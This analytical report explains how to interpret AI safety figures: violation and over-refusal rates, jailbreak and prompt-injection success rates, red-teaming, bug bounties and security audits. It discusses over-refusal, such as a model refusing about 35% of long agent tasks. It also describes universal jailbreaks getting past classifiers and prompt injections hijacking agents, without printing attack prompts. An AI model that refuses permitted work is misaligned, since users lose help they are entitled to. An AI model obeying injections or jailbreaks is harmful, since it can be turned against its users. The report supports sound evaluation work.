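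Other Anthropic results follow the same pattern. Claude Sonnet 5 refused malicious coding requests much more reliably than its predecessor, Sonnet 4.6, but also over-refused more. On the 16-area test, adding the claude.ai system prompt cut Fable 5.1's violation rate from 5.33% to 0.47% and raised its over-refusal rate from zero to 0.34%, which seems a good tradeoff for a consumer app.

The trade-off isn't always necessary, since a model that understands requests better can improve both rates. OpenAI plots the two rates on one chart, which is more informative than either rate alone, and reports that GPT-6 Astra improves on GPT-5.6 and GPT-5.5 in both.

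Even together, the two rates may not describe the product people use. Anthropic reports that Claude Fable 5 refused 0.01% of benign requests on the API. But according to DeepLearning.AI's *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, the testing company Vals AI found that Fable 5 refused nearly all of the company's biology and cybersecurity questions. The model refused about 35% of the long tasks in the Agents' Last Exam test.

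The tests used different questions, but the safeguards probably explain most of the difference. Anthropic's figure comes from the model without its additional production safeguards, while the outside testers used the released product, which blocks many biology and cybersecurity requests. When it blocks one, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, can answer instead. Vals AI therefore published two sets of scores, one including the older model's answers and one counting every refusal as a failure. A biologist choosing a model would learn more from Vals AI's scores than from the 0.01%.

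### Why companies' scores don't line up

Comparing violation rates across companies would require the same prompts, policy and grader, and Anthropic and OpenAI share none of these. Anthropic's single-message test uses requests that are harmful or clearly break the company's rules. OpenAI chose cases that its existing models did not yet handle ideally, because its older tests had become too easy to show much progress. A lower score on OpenAI's test therefore doesn't necessarily mean that a model is less safe.

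The meaning of a score can also change between one company's cards. OpenAI warns readers not to compare its new results directly with those in earlier cards, because its policies, graders and data change. To allow some comparison, it reruns older models and lists their scores beside those of the new model. Anthropic does the same. For the September card, Anthropic also replaced its test of influence operations (covert campaigns to sway public opinion) with a new one that has 16 scenarios and ten conversations for each. The new grading rules count partial help as harmful, so a model could score worse even if its behaviour hadn't changed.

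Anthropic also warns against comparing scores across categories, because it uses a different rubric for each. The 84% for child safety and the 60% for self-harm therefore don't show that the model is safer with one subject than the other.

Some results only compare a model with an earlier one. In the summary of its Opus 5 card, Anthropic writes that the model "performs comparably to Claude Opus 4.8" on harmful content, which helps only readers who know how Opus 4.8 performed. Google's November 2025 card for Gemini 3 Pro gives content-safety results as changes from Gemini 2.5 Pro, without the underlying rates. An improvement of two percentage points could mean that violations fell from 2.5% to 0.5%, or from 30% to 28%. A customer might accept a model with a violation rate of 0.5% but reject one with a rate of 28%.

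Choosing prompts that earlier models got wrong can also make progress look larger than it is. A model's answers vary between attempts, so some of the earlier failures were due to chance. A new model that was no better overall would probably get some of those prompts right and appear better. OpenAI's tests may have this problem, though Astra's gains also appear in other kinds of tests.

### What a perfect score leaves open

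A model that makes no mistakes in 1,000 tests could still fail about 0.3% of the time. If its true failure rate is p, its chance of passing n independent tests in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ, which is about 5% when p is 0.3% and n is 1,000. Statisticians conventionally use 5% as the cutoff for ruling out a failure rate, which gives the **rule of three**: after n tests without a failure, the true failure rate could be as high as about 3/n.

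If a model has no failures in 1,000 tests, its real failure rate could still be anywhere from zero to 0.3%. At 0.3%, it would fail 30,000 times across 10 million similar requests. To support a claim that a model fails less than once in 10,000 requests, a developer would need about 30,000 tests without a failure.

Anthropic's election test has 300 harmful prompts. Opus 5, Sonnet 5, Fable 5 and Mythos 5 all scored 100% on the API, but their true violation rates could still be as high as 1%. The new model failed once, scoring 99.67%, and its true rate could be as high as about 1.6%. One failure in 300 is far too little evidence to conclude that safety declined. Anthropic prints a margin of error beside the 99.67% but not beside the 100% scores, which makes the perfect scores look more certain than they are.

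The formula assumes that the tests are independent. Running each of 61 coding requests ten times gives 610 results, but 610 different prompts would give a much better estimate of how the model handles new requests. If the model reliably recognises a certain piece of malware as malicious, the tenth run adds almost nothing to the first. The extra runs mainly show how consistent the model is. Near-identical prompts cause the same problem, which a reader can't detect without seeing the prompts.

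### From test scores to real use

The rule of three applies only to requests like those in the test, but people mostly ask chatbots for help with things like emails, homework and code. OpenAI cautions that error rates on its Production Benchmarks don't represent average use, and gives a similar warning about its tests related to users under 18.

A test score can't be converted into a real-world failure rate without knowing how often comparable requests occur. Suppose a model fails 5% of a hard test and handles all easier requests correctly. If one conversation in 1,000 is as hard as the test, the model will fail in 500 of every 10 million conversations. If only one in 100,000 is that hard, the same model will fail in five.

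The real rate could also be worse than a test suggests, because real users may be less consistent or more patient than the people in a test set. A distressed user may return to the same subject for weeks, and a malicious user can keep rephrasing a request until something works. Deliberate attacks of that kind need separate tests. In OpenAI's higher-risk conversations about self-harm and violence, the model usually has to infer the danger from the whole exchange because no single message reveals it. OpenAI also runs these tests with a safeguard that combines warning signs from several conversations.

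However, both companies ran their main content tests without the classifiers that monitor conversations in the released product, so some of the failures they count would never reach a user. OpenAI does this to make sure that the model behaves safely by itself, and says it continues to monitor the same categories after launch. A random sample of real conversations would measure everyday failures more directly, but it would need to be very large to catch rare harms, and the grader would still miss some violations.

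### Shared benchmarks

Shared benchmarks remove some of these problems by giving every model the same prompts and grading rules. HELM Safety, from Stanford University, combines five existing tests of harmful requests, bias and over-refusal. AIR-Bench, also hosted by Stanford, has 5,694 prompts in 314 risk categories drawn from government regulations and companies' own policies. It is much broader than HELM Safety, but it has only about 18 prompts per category, too few to measure any one risk well.

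AILuminate, from the industry consortium MLCommons, covers 12 kinds of hazard and gives each system one of five grades, from Poor to Excellent. An Excellent grade requires fewer than 0.1% violating responses. By the rule of three, a system with no violating responses would need to be tested on about 3,000 prompts to support a claim that its rate is below 0.1%. MLCommons keeps the prompts for its official test secret so developers can't train their models on them.

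Few developers report results on shared benchmarks of this kind, according to Stanford's 2026 AI Index, an annual survey of the field. Anthropic's September contents list includes none of the three, but it does include the Bias Benchmark for Question Answering, one of HELM Safety's five tests. In this test, the model reads a short story and answers a question such as whether the old or the young person in it was forgetful. Some stories don't contain the answer, so the right response is "unknown". Fable 5.1's underlying model got 100% of those questions right, and 89.9% of the questions where the story does contain the answer.

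Outsiders can run the benchmarks themselves, and the Future of Life Institute used HELM Safety and AIR-Bench in its July 2026 index. They are two of nine indicators behind its grades for current harms:

| Company | Current harms grade |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | B- |
| OpenAI, Google DeepMind | C |
| Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud | C- |
| Meta, DeepSeek | D- |
| xAI, Mistral | F |

Z.ai and Alibaba did better than Meta here, although the Future of Life Institute's reviewers failed both on risk assessment. A company can evidently train a model to decline harmful requests without testing much for catastrophic risks. The institute described Alibaba's benchmark results as stronger than expected and advised Mistral to improve its weak results. But the grade also covers watermarking, privacy, safety incidents and military use, so a reader can't tell from xAI's F how often its model gives harmful answers.

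Public benchmarks also become saturated. For example, recent Claude models score about 100% on the bias test's "unknown" questions. OpenAI's harder replacement tests come from its own users' conversations, so outsiders can't run them. Anthropic, by contrast, published its political bias test, which has 1,350 pairs of prompts from opposing sides. A Claude model grades the answers in Anthropic's own runs, but anyone who doubts its impartiality can repeat the test with a different grader.

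## What do published jailbreak figures show?

People who want a forbidden answer often disguise the request or keep rephrasing it, so developers also test their models against deliberate attacks. The usual measure is the **attack success rate**, the share of attacks that get past the safeguards. The attacker is the user in a jailbreak, but someone else in a prompt injection. OpenAI mostly publishes the share of attacks its model withstood, so the attack success rate is 100% minus that figure.

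The test conditions matter as much as the percentage. OpenAI's card for GPT-6 Astra includes two results that both work out to 8.5%. In one test, 8.5% of jailbreak prompts about cyberattacks worked on the model, with one try each and no filters running. In the other, attackers using hidden instructions had 15 tries at each scenario with the safeguards on, and succeeded at least once in an estimated 8.5% of scenarios.

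### Old attacks and new ones

The easiest test to run uses a fixed list of attacks. OpenAI tested GPT-5.2 this way in December 2025, inserting known jailbreaks into requests from its ordinary harmful-content tests. A fixed list lets a developer try the same attacks on several models, but it soon becomes outdated because developers train their models to resist known attacks and attackers invent new ones.

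To test Astra, OpenAI had attacker models, including one called GPT-Red, write prompts designed to get past its earlier models. The table gives the share of prompts each model refused without the product's filters. GPT-6 Luna is a cheaper model in the same family as Astra.

| Jailbreak prompts | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6 Luna |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology, high risk | 5.8% | 97.3% | 73.8% |
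| Biology, severe | 10.3% | 98.2% | 73.0% |
| Violence, moderate | 21.6% | 94.7% | 77.0% |
| Violence, severe | 48.3% | 98.3% | 89.3% |
| Cyberattacks | 59.0% | 91.5% | 87.5% |

The jump from 5.8% to 97.3% exaggerates the improvement, since the attacker models wrote the prompts to beat older models. OpenAI says in the card that the older models' low scores don't represent real use. The same caution applies to the cyberattack figures, 91.5% against 59%, which OpenAI cites as evidence for its new training techniques. In another test in the same card, GPT-5.6 Sol responded safely to 94.3% of severe biology requests.

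Half of the prompts came from an attacker that OpenAI had not used to produce training data. These prompts help show whether Astra can resist unfamiliar attacks, but each score combines both halves. If all of Astra's failures on the cyberattack prompts came from the unfamiliar half, it refused only 83% of the prompts in that half.

OpenAI ran a second test with adaptive attackers, which read the model's replies and change tactics as a real attacker would. It had kept these attackers out of training, and they differed considerably from the ones used in training. OpenAI plots the results as a curve, and Astra did better than earlier models. This is probably stronger evidence of progress than the table, because Astra couldn't have learned these particular attacks.

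### One attempt or many

Suppose attempts are independent and each has a 1% chance of succeeding. The chance that 100 attempts all fail is 0.99^100, or about 37%, so the chance that at least one succeeds is about 63%. In general, if each attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

| Success rate per attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
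|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 63% |
| 1% | 10% | 63% | Over 99.9% |
| 5% | 40% | 99% | Over 99.9% |

Real attempts are rarely independent, and the formula gives too high a figure if success depends mostly on what the attacker asks for. In an extreme case, a model might always comply with 1% of requests and never with the rest. The average attack success rate would be 1%, but someone who tried the same randomly chosen request 100 times would also have a 1% chance of success. Developers can also interrupt a series of attempts. For example, OpenAI may apply stricter refusal rules to a suspicious account or suspend the account.

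The formula gives too low a figure if attackers learn from their failures, because their later attempts are then more likely to work. Attackers can also share what they find, so a jailbreak that took one person 1,000 attempts to discover may work the first time for everybody else.

In its test with adaptive attackers, OpenAI counts the model as successful only if it withstands every attempt in the attacker's budget. This measures resistance to repeated attempts without assuming that the attempts are independent, at least up to the largest budget tested.

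### The model alone or the whole product

OpenAI runs its own jailbreak tests on the model without the filters used in the released product. In the product, a fast classifier checks whether a conversation concerns biology or cybersecurity and passes anything it flags to a second model, which can block the answer. For some higher-risk uses, other classifiers monitor the model's internal activity as it writes and can pause the answer while another check runs.

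If those filters missed one in ten of the cyberattack jailbreaks that worked on Astra, the success rate would fall from 8.5% to 0.85%. The filters might miss more than that, because a request disguised well enough to get past the model might also get past them. OpenAI trains the model's biology refusals separately from its classifiers to make it less likely that both will fail on the same request.

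Testing only the whole product can hide a weak layer. SecureBio tested an early version of GPT-6.2 Astra with the outer classifiers off and found that it did not refuse requests for help evading biological screening. Earlier pre-release models, including GPT-6 Astra, had refused such requests in the same condition. SecureBio would have missed the problem with the classifiers on, but an attacker who found a way around them would have met little resistance from the early version.

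Stricter filters also block more legitimate work. Anthropic sets its classifiers to block some harmless requests that resemble dangerous ones, and it made this "safety margin" larger for Claude Fable 5 than for earlier models. An attack success rate, like a violation rate, should therefore be read alongside an over-refusal rate. OpenAI acknowledges that some of GPT-6 Luna's higher jailbreak scores may reflect a general tendency to refuse requests, including legitimate ones.

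### What counts as success

The safety margin also makes it harder to define a jailbreak. A classifier has failed if someone gets past it, even if they obtain only a harmless answer that it would normally block.

In June 2026, shortly after the release of Fable 5, an outside hacker claimed to have jailbroken the model with prompts, according to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*. Anthropic replied that some of the outputs hadn't come from Fable 5 and that the rest contained only general information that was already public. Anthropic counts a jailbreak as successful only if it provides meaningful help with real-world harm. A broader definition would include any answer that the model's rules forbid, whether or not it was useful.

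Outside researchers can avoid relying on the developer's judgement, but they still have to decide what counts as a successful jailbreak. In *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026), the Italian Institute of Artificial Intelligence ran four families of automated attack on Claude Opus 4.8, Fable 5 and Fable 5.1, covering 7,826 harmful aims in ten categories. An attack counted as successful only if at least four of five judge models considered the answer harmful. This threshold reduces false alarms but probably misses some borderline harmful answers. Using the same five judges for all three models makes the comparison fairer.

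Even with this demanding rule, the institute concluded that sustained automated attacks still reliably break the best-tested models. Anthropic claims that a review of recent use found no successful attempts to obtain genuinely dangerous content. Both findings can be true, because the institute counted harmful answers across ten categories, while Anthropic looked for the most serious ones in actual use.

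For outside testing of Astra, OpenAI judged a jailbreak's severity by first assessing how much forbidden help it got the model to give, then whether the model remained as capable while jailbroken. The second check matters because a jailbreak can also make the model's answers worse, and a badly designed cyberattack may not work.

### How the developers' figures compare

| Test | Attacks | Attempts | Filters | Attack success rate |
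|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: cyberattack jailbreaks | Fixed list | One per prompt | Off | 8.5% (GPT-5.6 Sol: 41%) |
| OpenAI: long conversations | Adaptive | Varying budgets | Off | Shown as a curve |
| OpenAI: prompt injection | Automated, from GPT-Red | Average per query | Not stated | 0.21% (GPT-5.6 Sol: 3.77%) |
| Gray Swan: prompt injection | 1,810 selected attacks | 15 per scenario | On | 8.5% (GPT-5.6 Sol: 27.0%) |

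The two prompt-injection tests show quite different improvements for Astra. The attack success rate fell about 18-fold in OpenAI's own test, but only about threefold in the test by Gray Swan, a company that specialises in attacking AI systems. The number of attempts explains little of this gap. If attempts were independent, Gray Swan's figures would correspond to success rates of about 2.1% per attempt for GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.6% for Astra, still only a 3.5-fold improvement.

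A more likely explanation is that OpenAI trained Astra against GPT-Red and then used GPT-Red's attacks in the test. Gray Swan's result is probably the better guide to how Astra handles unfamiliar attacks. But Gray Swan selected its attacks from contests held months before Astra's release, so they weren't tailored to Astra, and people attacking it today might do better.

In the summary of its June card, Anthropic also reports that Claude Mythos 5 had the best result yet on a Gray Swan prompt-injection benchmark, but it does not give the rate there. It says the model was otherwise broadly comparable to two earlier models in resisting attacks on agents. Anthropic reports that Claude Sonnet 5 resists prompt injection clearly better than Sonnet 4.6, based partly on a new benchmark. Neither statement is enough to rank Claude against Astra, because that would require testing both with the same attacks,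 number of attempts and safeguards.

The Future of Life Institute's index doesn't solve this problem for Google and Meta either, since none of its 37 indicators is specifically an attack success rate.

### Red teaming and universal jailbreaks

A universal jailbreak works across many different forbidden requests, so an attacker who has one doesn't need to find a new jailbreak for each step of a project. Finding one can therefore matter more than finding thousands of jailbreaks that each work on only one request. This is why developers report how hard people and machines searched for universal jailbreaks, and sometimes what they found.

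OpenAI estimates that one part of its automated red teaming of Astra took 200,000 GPU-hours, equivalent to running one specialised AI chip for about 23 years. The full total was larger, because this figure leaves out the computing used by the attacking models. The figure doesn't show how safe Astra is. If the search had found a serious jailbreak every 100 GPU-hours, the same total would be alarming. OpenAI reports that its searches found additional jailbreaks that produced help with developing cyberattacks, and that it added defences against them, but it doesn't say how many jailbreaks it found or how long each took to find.

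Four private red-teaming organisations also tested Astra's safeguards and found no jailbreak that met OpenAI's severity criteria. The result is encouraging, particularly because these groups could see which safeguard had blocked an attack. But OpenAI's internal testers had more information, including the model's chain of thought and the safeguards' internal rules. The four groups may have missed a serious jailbreak because of their limited access and time.

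The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, had more success against the previous generation. According to the security company Penligent, OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 records that the institute found universal jailbreaks for cybersecurity in every round of testing before launch, some of them within hours. The jailbreaks worked over long tasks, such as finding software flaws and developing attacks, and did not seem to make the model less capable. OpenAI reproduced the reported attacks and added defences before release, but the institute expected further testing to uncover similar jailbreaks.

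Readers of the card's introduction would probably not expect the institute's findings, because OpenAI calls the GPT-5.6 safeguards "our most robust yet" there. That claim only compares the safeguards with earlier ones, so it could be true even if skilled testers needed only hours to get around them. OpenAI deserves credit for including the findings, which are more informative than the comparison.

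SecureBio also reported weaker results for Astra than OpenAI did. With safeguards on, Astra refused 82.9% of the biology requests that SecureBio thought it should refuse, up from 66.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol. In OpenAI's biology tests, which ran without the filters, Astra responded safely to 99.8% of severe requests and 97.0% of those that could serve good or bad ends. SecureBio may have wanted refusals for some requests that OpenAI allows, and it has noted that the answers a model gives can vary greatly in risk. Both organisations found an improvement, but someone who saw only OpenAI's figures would think that far fewer requests get through. Astra also blocked 4.7% of SecureBio's harmless requests, compared with 1% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

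### What a falling success rate supports

When a developer runs the same attacks on two models, with the same number of attempts and the same grading, a lower success rate against the newer model is good evidence that it resists those attacks better. The evidence is stronger if the attacks were new to both models and outsiders chose them. OpenAI's adaptive attackers and Gray Swan both had less success against Astra than against GPT-5.6 Sol, so Astra is very likely harder to attack.

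A determined attacker may still succeed. OpenAI thinks any model of this kind probably has some universal jailbreaks, and it aims to make finding them take considerable time and effort. The time skilled testers need to find one would measure progress towards that goal more directly than a success rate. An increase from a few hours to several weeks would deter many casual attackers, though perhaps not a well-funded criminal group.

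A good result also may not carry over to the next model. Mowshowitz reports that OpenAI saw jailbreak resistance get worse while it was working on GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, and responded by adjusting what both models refuse. He thinks this only partly fixed the problem. A customer moving from GPT-6 Astra to GPT-6.2 Astra therefore can't assume that September's jailbreak figures still apply.

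## What do bug bounties cover, pay for and reveal?

After releasing a model, developers rely partly on outsiders to find flaws that their own tests missed, and they pay for some of this work through bug bounties. AI companies run two kinds of bounty. Security bounties cover ordinary software flaws, such as a bug that lets one customer read another's chats. Behaviour bounties cover flaws in how the model itself behaves, such as obeying a prompt injection.

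The largest rewards are for software flaws. OpenAI pays up to $100,000 for an exceptional one, before bonuses, but that reward doesn't cover jailbreaks, such as persuading ChatGPT to explain how to make a nerve agent. A company's top reward is therefore a poor measure of how hard it is looking for jailbreaks.

### The main programmes

| Programme | Scope | Entry | Top reward | Secrecy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
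| OpenAI: security | Software flaws in products such as ChatGPT and Codex | Open | $100,000 ($172,000 with bonuses) | Until OpenAI agrees to publication |
| OpenAI: safety | Prompt injection, harmful acts by agents, leaks of OpenAI's secrets, evading account bans | Open | $7,500 | Same rules as the security bounty |
| OpenAI: biology | Universal jailbreaks | By application | $50,000 | Confidentiality agreement |
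| Anthropic: model safety | Universal jailbreaks, mainly for biological threats | By application | $35,000 | Confidentiality agreement |
| Google: AI products | Harmful acts by AI products, data leaks, model theft | Open | $20,000 | Researcher chooses when to publish, after warning Google |
| Meta: AI products | Privacy and security flaws | Open | $30,000 | Until Meta has had reasonable time to investigate |

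The details for Google and Meta come mainly from the Future of Life Institute's July index, so the terms may have changed since. The index found no bounty at DeepSeek, Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud or Mistral, and xAI's bounty excluded model behaviour. Anthropic has a separate bounty for software flaws.

In its summary, the institute says Meta's bounties "cover catastrophic risk factors", but in its detailed entry it says they cover only privacy and security problems, such as extracting training data from a model. The detailed entry is probably more accurate, because it gives examples and payment limits. If so, someone who got Meta's model to help with a biological weapon would not qualify for the $30,000.

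### Which model failures qualify

OpenAI used to exclude model behaviour from its bug bounty entirely. In older rules, from when its top reward was $20,000, OpenAI explained that safety issues are "not individual, discrete bugs that can be directly fixed". That is a fair description of many jailbreaks. An engineer can correct a faulty line of code and confirm that the attack no longer works, but stopping a jailbreak may require retraining the model, and a slightly different wording may still succeed.

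OpenAI (2026) opened its Safety Bug Bounty in March for problems that cause harm without being security flaws. Many involve agents, which act on a user's behalf, for example by browsing the web. A prompt injection qualifies if it hijacks another person's agent, makes it do something harmful or leak sensitive data, and works at least half the time. Jailbreaks are still out of scope. OpenAI must also be able to fix the problem through a clear set of steps, according to ITPro's *OpenAI is cracking down on AI misuse*.

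*The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs*, a 2026 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, notes that Google also doesn't pay for jailbreaks that only produce forbidden content. Biology is therefore the main subject on which developers have a standing offer to pay for jailbreaks.

Cyberattacks are the most obvious gap in bounty coverage. The UK AI Security Institute found universal jailbreaks for cybersecurity in GPT-5.6, but OpenAI currently has no standing bounty for them, although it sometimes makes exceptions and runs private campaigns on particular harms. Anthropic's 2024 bounty, announced in *Expanding our model safety bug bounty program*, included cybersecurity, but Anthropic's current rules concentrate on biological threats.

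Contests fill some of this gap. In October, Gray Swan offered $300,000 in prizes for ways to jailbreak leading companies' models, according to *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* (Kahn, 2026). Entries can later contribute to published figures, as they did in Gray Swan's test of GPT-6 Astra.

### How the biology bounties work

OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) offered $25,000 to the first person to find a single prompt that made GPT-5.5 answer all five of OpenAI's biology questions, starting from an empty chat and without triggering moderation. Only the model in the Codex desktop app counted. OpenAI could pay smaller amounts for partial success.

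Someone trying to make a weapon wouldn't need to meet all these conditions. They could, for example, use a different prompt for each question. OpenAI's *GPT-5 Bio Bug Bounty Program* (2025) offered $10,000 to the first team that got all ten questions answered with several prompts, but the GPT-5.5 rules had no separate prize for this.

OpenAI (2026) turned the biology bounty into an ongoing private programme in July and doubled the reward to $50,000. The programme covers OpenAI's frontier models "starting with GPT-5.6", but the company promised to communicate later changes in scope only to participating researchers. Outsiders may therefore not know which models and products the researchers are testing at a given time.

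Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program*, which runs on the bounty platform HackerOne, gives accepted participants a set of harmful biology questions and free access to the model and classifiers that protect Anthropic's latest release. Anthropic pays up to $35,000 for each new universal jailbreak, depending on how detailed and accurate the resulting answers are. Unlike the GPT-5.5 prize, this gives people a reason to keep looking after someone else has succeeded.

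Anthropic raised its top reward from $15,000 in 2024 to $25,000 in the 2025 round announced in *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program*. It may have done so because jailbreaks had become harder to find, or because too few skilled people were applying.

### What the programmes have paid

OpenAI's security bounty has the longest public record. By mid-June 2023, about 4,500 researchers had signed up and OpenAI had accepted 50 flaws, paying an average of about $786 each, or roughly $39,000 in total, according to The Record's *ChatGPT's maker has over 4,500 hackers looking for bugs*. By late March 2026, OpenAI had rewarded 417 flaws, as Quinn reported in *OpenAI Launches AI Safety Bug Bounty*. The average payment over the previous three months was $590.95, about 0.6% of the $100,000 maximum.

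Even a serious flaw could earn much less than the maximum. In September 2026, the security startup Hacktron AI used Claude to help it break into OpenAI employees' accounts and reach an internal code repository. OpenAI paid $6,500, according to *Cybersecurity Startup Uses Claude AI to Hack OpenAI, Earns $6,500 Bug Bounty* (Waqas, 2026). The three researchers had combined two flaws and spent just under $3,000 on AI use (Kanchwala, 2026, *Indian Hackers Used Anthropic's Claude To Breach OpenAI Systems*), so they kept a little over $3,500 for their work. A criminal group would probably have paid far more for the same access.

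OpenAI has since increased its rewards. The midpoints of its reward ranges for medium, high and critical flaws more than quadrupled on average, according to *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses* (Pogorelec, 2026). OpenAI now pays a base reward of up to $30,000 for a critical flaw in a core product, and up to $100,000 for an exceptional one. Bonuses for well-documented reports and for regular contributors can bring the total to $172,000. OpenAI also topped up bounties from the previous 30 days, but Hacktron's was too old to qualify.

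Much less is on record about bounties for model behaviour. The Safety Bug Bounty pays up to $7,500, at OpenAI's discretion, according to SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Launches Bug Bounty Program for Abuse and Safety Risks*. A few days after the launch, Quinn found two rewards, averaging $500. When OpenAI doubled its biology reward in July, it didn't say whether anyone had won the earlier one.

Anthropic disclosed much more about a public contest it held in February 2025. It invited anyone to attack a version of Claude that used Constitutional Classifiers, the filters its current bounty also tests. Participants had to get through eight levels of questions about chemical weapons. They sent more than 300,000 messages and spent an estimated 3,700 hours on the task. Four people passed every level, one of them with a universal jailbreak, and Anthropic paid the winners $55,000 in total.

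Anthropic published both the outcome of the contest, one universal jailbreak, and the effort it took, about 3,700 hours of attempts. A single contest gives only a rough estimate, and Anthropic has since updated the classifiers. But a similar figure for each new model would show whether universal jailbreaks were becoming harder to find.

### What testers may tell the public

Participants in Anthropic's jailbreak bounty may say that the programme exists and that they belong to it. Without permission, they may not disclose any jailbreak, even one that Anthropic has fixed. They also may not discuss the test questions, the classifiers or the models they tested. OpenAI's confidentiality agreement for the GPT-5.5 bounty covered all prompts, model answers, findings and communications. If a company were slow to fix a serious problem, the person who found it would need the company's permission to warn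 customers.

Companies have good reasons for some of this secrecy. Anyone who reads about a universal jailbreak could use it to seek help with a weapon until the company blocks it. Publishing the questions would also show attackers which information the company considers most dangerous.

These reasons mostly don't apply to totals. OpenAI and Anthropic could publish how many people took part in their biology bounties, how long they spent and how many universal jailbreaks they found, without revealing how the jailbreaks worked. Anthropic did this for its 2025 contest.

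People who find software flaws have more freedom to publish. In its security bounty rules, Anthropic supports researchers' right to publish their findings but asks them to wait for its written confirmation, for which it sets no deadline. OpenAI's older rules set a target of 90 days for authorising publication.

The software industry also keeps a public list of vulnerabilities, each with a CVE number, so that companies and researchers can refer to the same flaw. OpenAI (2025) can assign these numbers to flaws in its own products, but its policy excludes jailbreaks, and it generally doesn't assign them to flaws on its own servers, where much of ChatGPT runs. A serious flaw there may therefore leave no public record unless the person who found it publishes a description.

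### Why silence is weak evidence

Suppose a model has a serious flaw and 20 people test it, each with an independent 5% chance of finding the flaw. The chance that all 20 miss it is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. A reader who initially gave the flaw a 50% chance of existing should still give it about a 26% chance after learning that none of the 20 found it.

The chance that everyone misses the flaw depends heavily on how many people seriously tried to find it. With five such testers it is 77%, and with 100 it is 0.6%. Sign-ups are a poor guide to that number, since many people who join a programme may never test anything. Testers may also use the same methods, and if all 20 try the same well-known tricks, their combined failure is only slightly more informative than one person's.

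Those calculations assume the reader knows that nobody found the flaw. When testers are bound by a confidentiality agreement, the public usually doesn't know that. Three of the 20 testers might have found the flaw and collected a reward, and outsiders would still hear nothing.

### Criticism of OpenAI's safety bounty

An Effective Altruism Forum post criticises OpenAI's Safety Bug Bounty for rewarding only six reports. The average payment over the previous three months was $250, OpenAI's minimum. The author thinks the most likely explanation is that OpenAI's products are already fairly robust, but suggests that too few people may know about the programme or that OpenAI may be defining valid reports narrowly to save money.

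OpenAI doesn't disclose which reports it has accepted or rejected, so outsiders can't tell which explanation is right. This seems to be the post's strongest criticism. The six rewards are weaker evidence, because the public may have had only a few months to submit reports. The post dates the programme to July 2025, but OpenAI didn't announce it publicly until March 2026.

The post also objects to the requirement that an attack work at least 50% of the time. It treats this as a general rule, but OpenAI's announcement applies it only to prompt injections and the data leaks they cause. Even there, the threshold seems too high. If 10,000 people's agents read a web page containing a prompt injection that worked 10% of the time, the injection would hijack about 1,000 of them.

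OpenAI needs to distinguish a real flaw from a one-off mistake, and to check that a fix has worked. But a researcher could show that an attack is real by recording 100 attempts, of which ten succeeded. Under the programme's detailed rules, which the post quotes, OpenAI accepts less reliable attacks if their impact is high and the researcher can demonstrate that they aren't flukes. It's unclear how this fits with the 50% threshold in the announcement.

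The post recommends that developers publish real examples of accepted and rejected reports, explain each decision, and leave out details that would help attackers. This would save researchers from wasting time on flaws that don't qualify. It would also let outsiders judge whether a company was rejecting reports of serious problems.

### Safe harbour and shared reporting

Someone who tests a chatbot in good faith can look just like an attacker, so a safe harbour, meaning a promise not to take legal action, matters even to people who don't want a reward. In its security bounty rules, Anthropic offers one to people who make a good-faith effort to find and report flaws, if they follow conditions such as attacking only their own accounts and not keeping any data they come across. Anthropic alone decides whether someone has acted in good faith.

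The promise doesn't mention account bans, and the same rules put jailbreaks out of scope. The company asks people to report jailbreaks by email, but it isn't clear whether the promise protects those who do. OpenAI's older rules were more explicit and extended the safe harbour to research on model behaviour, though this research generally earned no reward. Neither company can promise that prosecutors or other companies won't act against researchers.

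Confidentiality also makes it harder to warn other developers. A jailbreak that works on Claude might well work on OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra too. For software flaws, Anthropic promises never to stop researchers from reporting similar problems to other organisations. Its published terms for the jailbreak bounty contain no such promise, so a participant would apparently need Anthropic's consent before telling OpenAI about a jailbreak.

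In 2025, a group led by the AI researcher Shayne Longpre proposed a shared system for reporting AI flaws. Researchers would use a standard form, companies would offer safe harbour, and a coordinating body would pass each report to every developer whose models might be affected. The body would have to protect its files, because attackers could use a collection of working jailbreaks. It would also need to decide when a company had done enough to fix a jailbreak, which is harder than confirming that a software patch works.

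## What do security certifications attest?

Most companies that buy an AI product never learn what its bug bounty found. Their security teams ask instead for the certificates and audit reports in the developer's trust centre. These audits cover less than many buyers assume, and readiness for HIPAA, the US health-privacy law, involves no certificate.

| Credential | Who sets the criteria | Who checks | What they examine | How long it lasts | What the public usually sees |
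|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SOC 2 Type I | American Institute of CPAs (AICPA) | Accounting firm | Design of the controls | Describes one date | A badge |
| SOC 2 Type II | AICPA | Accounting firm | Samples of records showing whether the controls worked | Describes a past period, often six or 12 months | A badge |
| ISO/IEC 27001 | The standards bodies ISO and IEC | Private certification body | Security policies, risk assessments and samples of records | Three years, with annual audits | A short certificate |
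| ISO/IEC 42001 | ISO and IEC | Private certification body | AI policies, risk assessments and samples of records | Three years, with annual audits | A short certificate |
| HIPAA readiness | US law | No certifier | Nothing | As long as the contract | An offer to sign a contract |

### What the auditors do

A SOC 2 examination starts from the company's own description of its controls, such as a rule that it closes a departing employee's accounts within one working day. For a Type I report, the accountant judges only whether the controls were suitably designed. For a Type II report, the accountant also tests whether they worked, for instance by picking some of the people who left and checking when they lost access.

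Sampling limits what the accountant can conclude. Suppose 1,000 people left during the year, and the accountant checks 25 of their accounts and finds that none were closed late. By the same reasoning as the rule of three, up to about 110 of the 1,000 accounts (11%) could still have been closed late.

The AICPA sorts its criteria into five categories, and only security is required. According to OpenAI's *Trust Portal*, the company's latest Type II report covers security, availability, confidentiality and privacy from July 1, 2025 to June 30, 2026. It does not cover the fifth category, processing integrity, which concerns whether a system processes data completely and accurately. The period ended before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September, so the report contains no evidence about how the controls have worked since that release.

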